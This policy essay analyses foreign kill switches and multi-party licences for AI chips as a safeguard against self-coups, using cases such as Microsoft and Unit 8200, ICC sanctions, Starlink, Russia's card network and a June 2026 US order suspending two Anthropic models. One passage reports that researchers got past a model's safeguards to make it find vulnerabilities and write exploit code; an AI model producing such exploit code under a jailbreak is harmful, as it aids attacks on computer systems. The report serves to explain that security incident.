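A company may have less to lose than an allied government from acting against a friendly state, or may face different pressure. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the archive was in the Netherlands. Some Microsoft employees had already been protesting for months over the company's work for the Israeli military.

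Microsoft opened an external review nine days later. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and cited its rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had relied on its own business records rather than the customer's data. Other services continued, including cybersecurity work for Israel.

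In this case, a foreign supplier, Microsoft, did act against the military of a state friendly to its own. It acted 50 days after the first report, which came from journalists rather than from the company. A review that Microsoft announced in May had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Keyholders who could see only whether chips were running would know even less about what a government was doing with them.

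The cut-off also came too late to keep the archive on Microsoft's servers. According to The Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. A government with locked chips in its own buildings could not switch suppliers so easily. But that difficulty would also make refusal far more serious than closing part of a customer's account. The company would have to expect retaliation against all its business in the country, and the company's home government might also intervene.

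### When doing nothing stops the chips

Aid normally continues unless someone stops it, so Swedlund argues that it is harder to suspend when more people can block a change. In her survey, 25% of officials at national agencies with their own development minister thought a suspension very likely if civil liberties worsened, compared with 10% at multilateral agencies, where many governments have a say. Agencies are also under pressure to spend their budgets, because parliaments may take unspent money as a sign that the agencies didn't need it.

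Under an expiring licence, the chips stop unless enough keyholders sign. Disagreement and delay, which protect a friendly leader from sanctions, would then hurt that leader.

The effect could be large. In the earlier example, two of the seven keyholders obey the host government. Suppose each of the five abroad independently has a 30% chance of wanting to stop the chips, a 30% chance of being unable to decide, and a 40% chance of wanting them to continue. If stopping the chips required five votes, all five would have to want it, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening (0.3^5). If running the chips required five signatures, they would stop if any three of the five refused or failed to decide, which has a 68% chance of happening.

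The calculation overstates how well the licence would work, because it assumes that an undecided keyholder does not sign. To be useful against a self-coup, the licence would have to be renewed every few days, or roughly 100 times a year, and almost every renewal would be uneventful. The keyholders would soon be tempted to leave the signing to a junior official or a computer program. If they did, undecided keyholders would sign automatically, and the chance of stopping the chips would fall from 68% to 16%. Allied governments also tend to consult each other before taking a risk, so if one large ally decided to keep signing, the others might follow.

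Everyone would also regard a missing signature as a hostile act if the chips had received a new licence every day for ten years. The host government would blame the keyholders for whatever stopped working, and the keyholders' own ministers would ask why they had broken a routine during a crisis. The keyholders themselves would see refusal as abnormal, even though the chips require a signature by default.

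American aid to Egypt is again a warning that a foreign government may not hold a friendly one to its conditions. Congress has attached human rights and democracy conditions to part of the annual military aid, which is withheld unless officials certify progress or waive the conditions. Officials have withheld some of the money in some years, but in September 2024 the Biden administration used a waiver to release the full $1.3 billion, citing American national interests.

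Renewal at least leaves a record of who approved what, because someone has to sign. A parliament or newspaper in the keyholder's country can then ask why. That might help in a democracy where the public cares about the host country, provided the signatures are public and the keyholder cannot blame an automated system for the decision.

### Rules agreed in advance

Written criteria could make it easier for keyholders to refuse a friendly government, because they could say they had no choice. The criteria would also make it harder to exploit the veto in a trade dispute. If the criteria were in a treaty, the keyholders could not claim they lacked authority, as ICANN did in 2022.

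Governments have written rules of this kind for coups. *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (2017) describes how opposition to coups entered international rulebooks and laws after the early 1990s, but finds that the norm remained limited. American law requires aid to be cut off after a coup, but officials can avoid this by not recognising that a coup has happened. A rule for AI keyholders would have the same weakness if they had to determine that a self-coup was under way before they could stop signing.

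In *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025), Hosoi argues that the African Union has applied its rules more consistently than critics suggest. Hosoi examined the coups since 2007 and found that the organisation lifted sanctions only after civilian-led transitions or elections, but rarely imposed them for coups that were not purely military. This suggests that partners can enforce a narrow rule against each other, but also that a leader would get around it by taking power in a way the rule doesn't cover.

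A more promising criterion would leave the judgement to an institution in the host state. For example, the keyholders could agree to stop signing if the host's parliament or highest court asked them to, or if the government prevented either from meeting. In South Korea, the Assembly's vote would have given them a clear instruction within three hours. An ally would have found it much easier to obey that vote than to decide for itself that Yoon had acted unlawfully.

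The same rule would have done nothing about Turkey's purge, because parliament had approved the emergency and the government had removed thousands of judges. In Egypt, the lower house of parliament had been dissolved a year before the coup. A leader who controls the majority, or replaces the court before making an obvious move, can satisfy the rule while the keyholders keep signing. The keyholders would then have to rely on their own judgement again, and they would have good reason to give a friendly government the benefit of the doubt.

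## Who can give orders to the foreign keyholder?

A keyholder who is willing to refuse a friendly government may not be free to do so. Moving a key abroad puts it out of reach of the host government's police, but gives power to whoever can command the person or company that holds it. That may be the keyholder's own government, an employer, or a country whose banks and software the keyholder depends on. Any of them could make a keyholder sign when they ought to refuse, or refuse when they ought to sign. Three recent episodes show outsiders controlling a service that someone else relied on, but all three concern withholding the service, so they are better evidence about wrongful refusals than about forced signatures.

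### Ways to put pressure on a keyholder

Many states can legally compel technology firms, including the United States, China, Britain and the members of the European Union. Firms usually treat such orders as routine. In May 2026, a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) under oath. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Google receives about 15,000 official requests a year in France and answers 80% of them. Google attributed the unanswered requests to deleted content, closed accounts and bad wording.

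Sanctions forbid people under a government's jurisdiction to deal with a named person or organisation. Americans who provide services to someone under US sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article. Because so many banks and companies depend on American business, US sanctions can also hurt people who live elsewhere. A host government with that much economic power could use sanctions directly against foreign keyholders whom its police could not arrest.

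Governments can influence companies through licences and contracts. An American company, for example, needs a government licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government can restrict what the company collects or distributes. A company that sells a lot to its own government may obey an informal request for fear of losing the next contract.

Governments can put pressure on individual keyholders through their citizenship, families and property. A citizen of the host state who lives abroad may be unable to return home safely after refusing to sign. Police can also reach relatives who stayed behind. In 2023, for example, Hong Kong police questioned relatives of activists who had fled abroad. A scheme based only on where keyholders live would not account for this pressure.

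### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, Quell reported for the Associated Press, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025). Khan had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, and banks in Britain, his home country, had also blocked his accounts. According to a passage of the story quoted on Belshaw's personal blog, the court's American employees had been warned that they risked arrest if they travelled to the United States.

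Microsoft disputed part of this, telling Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection" but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. That statement does not establish who disconnected Khan. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that in February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision. When an MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and Khan was cut off, Milward replied "We did", then added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, but still maintained that the court made decisions about user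 access.

An American sanction on one man led to him losing his account in another country, whoever disconnected it. In an email to a Dutch senator, Microsoft (2025) said that the sanction was originally much broader and that the Dutch government had helped to narrow it. Microsoft had held similar talks in Washington, and said it could continue serving the court as a result. The company kept its customer by persuading its own government, but a keyholder might fail to do that in a worse crisis.

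By December 2025, the United States had sanctioned 11 of the court's officials, but not the court itself. Even so, the prosecutor's office slowed for several months because staff did not know which activities might violate the sanctions. To be safe, companies facing the same uncertainty may overcomply by cutting off more than the law requires. The Dutch government was talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this.

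The court confirmed on 31 October 2025 that it was switching from Microsoft Office to openDesk, open-source software from a German state-owned company. The Justice Info article, published the following year, reported that the court was still working with Microsoft and that it was unclear how far the switch had progressed. The prosecutor's office also used other American companies' products to store and analyse evidence. Replacing office software is a modest step towards independence, and it was already taking months.

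### Starlink near Crimea

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk controls. In 2022, Ukrainian naval drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson claimed in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast.

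Musk denied this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it to Sevastopol to avoid escalating the war (Snopes, 2023). CNN and The Washington Post corrected their reports. Isaacson also withdrew the claim, explaining in a message quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had mistakenly thought Musk first decided on the policy the night of the attack. In another message, quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, he wrote that the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea. His correction relied on what Musk told him, so it is not independent evidence of when the policy began.

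In both versions, one owner decided whether another country's weapons would work. Musk later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from activating the service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to activate it. The decision was therefore only partly his, since Washington could have made it for him. If an AI company held a key, a controlling owner could override the company's lawyers and procedures. If the same owner controlled several of the companies holding keys, they would amount to a single keyholder.

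### The pause in intelligence and satellite images

In early March 2025, days after a public quarrel between President Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine. On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. Two days later, the American satellite company Maxar said that the US government had temporarily suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system it uses to share commercial satellite images with partners. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

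Press reports differed on whether the intelligence pause was complete or left some warnings of Russian attacks in place, and on how much it contributed to Ukraine's retreat in Russia's Kursk region that week. It is also unclear whether the pause produced the agreement, because Ukraine had lost American weapons deliveries at the same time and Zelensky had already begun to repair relations.

The suspension of the images shows that a government can control a service through a contract. The American government had bought the images and could decide which partners saw them, so it did not need to order Maxar to drop a customer. A foreign veto might have a similar weakness if the keyholders were independent but one government paid for the secure computers they signed with.

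### Promises of independence

Technology companies have promised several remedies because European customers fear American orders. In April 2025, Microsoft pledged to contest any government order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, using "all legal avenues available". If it lost, European partners would have access to computer code stored in Switzerland, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft pledges to protect European operations and unveils data center expansion*.

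Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, noted that the pledge is useful only while the American government obeys its courts. A lawsuit can also take months, and the order normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it. If AI chips needed new licences every few days, a keyholder ordered to refuse them would have stopped the chips long before winning the case, and one ordered to sign might already have approved dozens of licences.

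Company witnesses have also been reluctant to say they would disobey American orders. In June 2025, Microsoft France's chief lawyer, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, All About Industries reported. At the hearing in May 2026, the inquiry asked what the companies would do if they lost every appeal against an American order for data. Microsoft offered a written answer, and AWS said the situation had never arisen. Google said it cooperates when a judge asks, whether the judge is American, French or German. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took the lack of a clear answer from Microsoft and AWS to mean that they would comply.

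The witnesses were also asked about cutting off a service, as distinct from handing over data. Google agreed that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who is under American sanctions, could not open a Gmail account even for private use. Microsoft called the probability of a kill switch extremely low or even non-existent, saying that using one would be suicidal for its business.

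Local ownership offers stronger protection. Bleu, a French cloud company created by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's technology, but Microsoft owns no part of the company. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Google owns about 5% of S3NS and has a non-voting observer seat. Google leaves software updates on a separate server, and Thales decides whether to install them.

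AWS relies on legal separation instead. In January 2026 it launched a European cloud with its own staff, management and copy of the source code, all in the European Union. The company says this cloud could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world and promises 12 months' notice before ending the service. The inquiry's chair was not fully satisfied and asked for written details of what would happen if the United States ordered AWS to stop.

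The separation from American suppliers also weakens with time. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if there is a problem with updates. Microsoft's technical director in France said that systems without updates do not stop overnight, and that the risks would take a few six-month periods to become serious. But Chatelain cited an estimate from France's cybersecurity agency that attackers need an average of five days to find and exploit a flaw.

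These arrangements would protect a host state from a wrongful refusal, but they would also defeat the purpose of a foreign veto, because a local operator that can run the chips without anyone abroad can do so for a leader attempting a self-coup. Keyholders would instead need to be beyond the control of both the host and their own governments. A country could, for example, give its key to an agency that ministers have no legal power to instruct. Its parliament could still change the law, but that would be slower and harder to hide than a minister's phone call to the agency.

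### Five keyholders or one government?

In the earlier example, a host's chips need five of seven signatures and its government controls two of the keyholders, so it needs three of the five abroad. Suppose each of the five independently has a 30% chance of yielding to pressure to sign. The chance that at least three yield is:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16%

If all five answer to one government, which itself has a 30% chance of yielding, the host gets its signatures 30% of the time. The average number of keyholders who yield is the same in both cases, 1.5, but under a single government they all yield together. The protection can disappear even when most of the governments involved are independent:

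| Who commands the five foreign keyholders | Chance that the host gets three signatures |
|---|---|
| Five separate governments | 16% |
| Three governments, with two, two and one | 22% |
| One government has three, two others have one each | 30% |
| One government has all five | 30% |

A government that commands three of the keyholders can supply all the signatures the host needs. If it withholds them, the other two keyholders cannot supply enough. Adding two independent countries to the three keyholders it commands therefore gives no protection against this threat.

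Independence helps only if each keyholder is more likely to resist than to yield. If each had a 70% chance of yielding, five independent keyholders would give the host its signatures 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single government. But one government with only a 10% chance of yielding would be a better safeguard than five independent keyholders that each had a 30% chance.

Separate governments may not be independent in practice, because a powerful host can threaten them all at once. In January 2026, President Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat. The eight included Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, which would be founding members of the AI project that Forethought describes.

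### Orders to refuse

The same table applies to a wrongful refusal, because it also takes three foreign keyholders to stop the chips. Suppose a government wants to win a trade dispute with the host and tells the keyholders not to sign. If each independently has a 30% chance of obeying, the chips stop 16% of the time. If all five answer to that government, and it has a 30% chance of getting its way, the chips stop 30% of the time.

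A government probably has more power over its own citizens and companies than these figures suggest. The host's best protection is therefore to ensure that no government can command more than two of the five. Two refusals would still leave five signatures, so even a government that fully controlled its own keyholders could not stop the chips without help from elsewhere.

A keyholder can obey an order to refuse by doing nothing. If a country sanctioned the host's data-centre operator, a lawyer might advise that country's keyholders not to sign until the rules were clear, and the licence could expire in the meantime. Overcompliance, which slowed the prosecutor's office in The Hague, could stop the chips without any government intending it. Countries could reduce this risk by exempting the signatures from their sanctions laws in advance, but they could later withdraw the exemption.

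Changing the quorum would reduce one danger but increase the other. If the chips needed only four signatures, four foreign keyholders would have to refuse to sign in order to block them. If each independently has a 30% chance of obeying an order to refuse, the chance of that is 3%. But the host would then need only two foreign signatures, and if each keyholder were equally likely to yield to the host, it would get them 47% of the time. If the chips needed six signatures, the two percentages would swap.

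## Can a foreign kill switch be used more than once?

The evidence is mixed on whether a foreign kill switch can be used more than once. Russia built its own card network after a brief cut-off in 2014, but banks around the world still obey American financial sanctions after decades of use. A government that tells its keyholders to withhold a signature may win a trade dispute, but the host then knows how the keys can be used against it. People often warn that a kill switch works only once, because every country that depends on the technology then looks for a replacement, and by the next crisis the switch controls very little. If this is right, keyholders should save a veto over AI chips for an emergency.

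### Threats and chokepoints

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is most useful as a threat, because the target gives way to avoid harm that has yet to come. Whoever has to carry out the threat has already failed to get what they wanted from it. Schelling added that a threat needs a matching promise, because the target must believe that giving way will spare it. Keyholders would break that promise if they stopped the chips over a tariff while the host government was respecting its constitution. The government would learn that it had to replace the chips to protect its computing supply, because good behaviour had not protected it.

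But keyholders also weaken a threat if they never carry it out, because would-be plotters notice when foreigners excuse a power grab.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, traces this kind of power to the few hubs that many global networks run through. One such hub is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange payments abroad. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic or shut others out, and Farrell and Newman call shutting others out the chokepoint effect. States that fear exclusion have a reason to build a way around the hub, but a hub is hard to replace because everyone else already uses it.

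In 2016, US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew warned that overusing financial sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system and make later sanctions less effective.

### When is it worth using the veto?

A simple model shows what keyholders give up by acting early. Suppose using the veto now would gain them *B*. A later emergency has probability *p*, and a working veto would then save something worth *L*. The veto survives until the emergency with probability *u* if they leave it unused and *s* if they use it now.

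If they use it now, they can expect *B* + *p* × *s* × *L*. If they wait, they can expect *p* × *u* × *L*. They should therefore use it now only if:

*B* > *p* × (*u* − *s*) × *L*

Let *p* be 0.3, *L* be 100 and *s* be 0.2. If the veto would certainly survive unused, *u* is 1 and the threshold is 24. If the host is already rebuilding, so that *u* is 0.5, the threshold falls to 9. Keyholders then gain less by saving the veto for later, so a host that visibly prepares for a cut-off may make one more likely.

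Suppose a self-coup already under way threatens a loss of 100, the same as the later emergency, and the veto has a chance *q* of stopping it. In the model, the gain from acting is then 100 × *q*, which exceeds 24 if *q* is above 24%. Even a veto that probably won't survive its first use is therefore worth using against a real self-coup, unless it is very unlikely to work. The risk of losing the veto after one use is mainly a reason not to use it in small disputes.

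Other hosts will see the refusal. If four of them rely on the same keyholders, and each becomes 40% likely to escape before its own emergency, each adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 to the expected loss from acting, and the threshold rises from 24 to 72. But a justified refusal might deter the host's next leader. If it reduced the chance of a later emergency in that country from 30% to 10%, the expected future loss would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8, and with no other hosts to consider, the threshold would fall to 8.

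### The order of 12 June 2026

The closest thing to a test of a foreign AI kill switch came in June 2026, although it cut off access to models rather than chips. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

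Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models kept working.

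The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Few people outside the government would have known that it could do this, so a country that judged its exposure by reading American law would have underestimated the risk. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. The department relied on existing law anyway, and one of Anthropic's customers, which had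 employees in Canada, sued.

On 26 June, the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, it withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that exporting the models no longer required a licence, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

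The American government gained from the order. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Washington had therefore restricted a second company's model within weeks, this time with a request instead of an order.

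### The reaction in Europe

The European Commission responded two days after the order. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also called the shutdown a further illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

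National politicians used stronger language in reactions that *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model and no longer could. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, called for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster, but also wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back.

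*Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, had urged the EU to explore bringing the supplier, Anthropic, into the bloc by offering legal certainty, market access and capital. Pröll admitted that people would doubt it could be done. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that European experts disagreed about what to do next.

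### What Europe bought, built and passed

The Commission published its main response, a package of measures for chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, on 3 June, nine days before the order. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the package aimed for €422 billion of investment over ten years but had no confirmed financing. One part, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. But only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

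Five months later, the act was still legislation in progress, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. Irion and Warso (2026) concluded in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act's procurement rules would probably preserve the status quo. In November, members of the European Parliament were still pressing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

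The most concrete step was a competition to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. The EU's supercomputing body opened it on 30 July, with strategic autonomy among its aims (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hoped to attract at least €20 billion of private money (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The EU had been planning the gigafactories since early 2025, so the shutdown cannot explain them. In November the organisers extended the deadline, and the schedule now runs to 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

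These data centres may also depend on American hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the gigafactories, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Europe would own more of the computers that run its AI, but would still depend on American companies and export policy to replace or expand them.

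In some ways Europe moved closer to the United States after the shutdown. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. In September it got access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The French company Mistral, the strongest European alternative, attracted a lot of attention, but its chief executive conceded that it did not yet have the best language models, according to The Next Web.

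Six months is too short to judge whether the United States will lose its power over European AI because of the order. A determined company can build a large data centre within months, but building a chip industry takes many years. Europe had started looking for alternatives before the order, so the effect of the shutdown is hard to separate from the effects of tariffs, the dispute over Greenland and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The clearest change so far is in what European politicians say they want.

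### Were the fears exaggerated?

Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a research institute in Washington, called European fears about the order "overblown" in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026). He described the order as a hasty reaction to an alleged security problem by officials using the only tool they had. He argued that the White House could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without making its most profitable companies shut off their services.

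The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, took nearly the opposite view in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), saying that the kill switch had now materialised. It thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software, was unlikely but a real risk. It also warned that keeping data and computers in France would not prevent the United States from switching off American services there.

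Reiners is probably right about the motive. The order affected American customers as well, and the government withdrew it without demanding anything from Europe. But a hospital that loses its software has the same problem whether Washington acted from malice or haste, so his point doesn't answer the Commission's argument for reducing dependence. Reiners thinks the United States should guarantee European access. According to him, Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, made this his main request when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and came back without even an informal promise.

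The order is also imperfect evidence about a veto over chips. Anthropic could stop the models immediately because it ran them for its customers, and they could switch to an older model or another company's the same evening. A government whose own chips stopped would have a stronger reason to escape the veto, but would need longer to do it. The product was also only three days old, so few organisations can have depended on it.

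### An Indian refinery loses its email

Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy in July 2025 was smaller and shorter, but it shows how using a kill switch can alarm a country that nobody was trying to punish. Nayara runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July in a package against Russia. Four days later, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services, applying European rules in India although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara.

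Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored its services on 30 July, eight days after suspending them. The refinery kept running during the suspension, and Russia did not change its conduct. *B* in the model was therefore close to zero, and the suspension gave large Indian companies a new reason to look for a second supplier.

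Even so, India did not turn away from American technology. Microsoft announced in December 2025 that it would invest $17.5 billion in India, and India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Indian ministers were promoting domestic software by then, but Nayara was only one reason, as the United States had also imposed heavy tariffs on Indian goods in August 2025. Email is easy to replace, and Nayara did so within days. A country can make itself less vulnerable to such a small cut-off without giving up the supplier.

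### Russia's payment cards

Russia provides the best evidence that using a kill switch can destroy it. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States imposed sanctions on Bank Rossiya and on the main owners of another bank, SMP Bank. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving cards from both banks. They reconnected SMP Bank within days because the sanctions covered its owners, not the bank itself.

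The cut-off affected only a small share of Russian cards, but that spring the government passed a law to create a national payment system. By 2015, Visa and Mastercard had to send their domestic Russian payments through a processing centre owned by the Russian central bank. The first cards from a Russian brand, Mir, appeared that December, and the government later required public employees and pensioners to receive their salaries and pensions on Mir cards.

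The preparation worked when Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their Russian cards stopped working abroad but kept working in Russian shops, because domestic payments no longer passed through the companies' networks. A brief cut-off of a few banks in 2014 had given Russia eight years to prepare for this much larger one. In that time, Russia let the companies stay and kept their cards in use, but removed their power to stop domestic payments.

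The replacement worked much less well outside Russia. Several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir cards in September 2022, after the US Treasury warned that dealing with the Russian system could expose them to sanctions. Russia also built an alternative to SWIFT after 2014, but few foreign banks used it. Russia had moved much of its foreign reserves from dollars into euros, but this made little difference when Western governments froze about $300 billion of the reserves in 2022, because European governments joined in.

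### Sanctions that still bite

Using a chokepoint does not necessarily destroy it, since American financial sanctions have kept their force despite repeated use. The US Treasury's 2021 review counted 912 sanctions designations in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021. Foreign banks still close accounts and refuse payments to avoid losing access to dollars. The dollar's share of the world's official currency reserves has fallen from about 70% in 2000 to below 60%, a gradual decline given how heavily the US has used sanctions.

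A foreign kill switch was used against Iran twice. SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012, reconnected them in 2016 after a nuclear agreement, and cut off some of them again in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions. Iran's crude oil exports fell by more than half after each cut-off, although restrictions on buyers and shipping also contributed. In the six years between the cut-offs, Iran did not find an alternative to SWIFT that foreign banks would use on a large scale. Its exports later recovered, mainly through discounted sales to Chinese refiners.

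Rich allies of the United States did no better. Britain, France and Germany created a company called INSTEX in 2019 so that European firms could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. European companies cared more about the American market than about Iran, so few wanted to use INSTEX.

Sanctions can keep hurting their targets for years without stopping them. The sanctions on Russia raised the cost of the war but didn't end it, and the Iranian government remained in power under sanctions. A veto over AI chips is harder to make effective, because a leader who kept even a tenth of the chips running might have enough for surveillance and policing.

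### Would AI chips be more like cards or dollars?

The scarcity of chipmakers makes it easier to use a kill switch repeatedly, because even a rich country would need years to replace its chips. Europe's slow progress since June suggests that anger does little to shorten that time. Chips also age, so a host that broke the locks on its current chips would still need a source of new ones without locks. If the keyholders' countries could also withhold chipmaking machines, the host might have to wait many years.

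An unlocked AI chip, however, would work in its own data centre whether or not anyone abroad accepted it. Mir cards failed in Turkey because Turkish banks refused them, and INSTEX failed because companies didn't want to use it. The main reason financial chokepoints have lasted therefore doesn't apply to chips. The host would also have physical possession of the locked chips, whereas Iran never had physical control of SWIFT's computers.

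The time the host needs to escape matters most. Suppose the later emergency is equally likely to come at any point in the next ten years, the veto would survive if unused, and the host starts trying to escape as soon as the keyholders use it. If the host has to replace the chips, which takes eight years, *s* is 0.8 and the threshold for using the veto is only 6. If its engineers can break the locks in a year, *s* is 0.1 and the threshold is 27. The veto could be reusable in the first case and nearly single-use in the second, but the keyholders might not know in advance which case they were in.

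The United States could probably escape faster than Europe, because its companies design most of the leading AI chips and TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Other hosts might turn to China. Reiners notes that the American government relaxed its restrictions on selling Nvidia chips to China in 2025, on the grounds that tight controls would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. If officials feared that export controls alone would lose them Chinese customers, foreign keyholders should expect hosts to consider Chinese chips after a shutdown, even if those chips are slower.

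A refusal to sign would at least be easy to reverse. Visa and Mastercard haven't returned to Russia, but keyholders could start signing again the next day. They may therefore be tempted to suspend signing briefly as a warning, but the cut-offs of 2014 and 2025 suggest that this can be a poor choice. Both lasted only days for some of those affected, achieved little, and gave the target practice for a longer one.

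## How do governments respond when they suspect a foreign switch in their technology?

Russia began building its own card network after Visa and Mastercard cut off two Russian banks. A government may also start replacing a technology on the suspicion alone that someone abroad could switch it off. In 2025 China discouraged its companies from buying an American AI chip partly for this reason, although it already wanted them to buy Chinese chips. A Norwegian transport company, Lithuania and most European owners of the F-35 fighter chose cheaper responses than replacement. Governments often tolerate a possible foreign switch when removing it would cost too much. But a leader planning a power grab has the most reason to pay for removing it, so the foreign veto may disappear from the countries that most need it.

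### From a bill in Washington to a summons in Beijing

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that would require checks on where exported chips are. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains one method, in which the chip periodically answers a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This method can establish that a chip is outside China but cannot turn it off.

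Other American proposals could stop chips from working. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried a report that the bill left room for later measures such as remote kill switches. Representative Bill Foster, who became a cosponsor, told Reuters that May that he also wanted chips that would not start without a proper licence. CNAS, a Washington research institute, had also discussed such licences. It wrote that chips from Nvidia and others already had many of the features needed to restrict their use, but that these features would need much stronger protection against a well-funded attacker who had the hardware.

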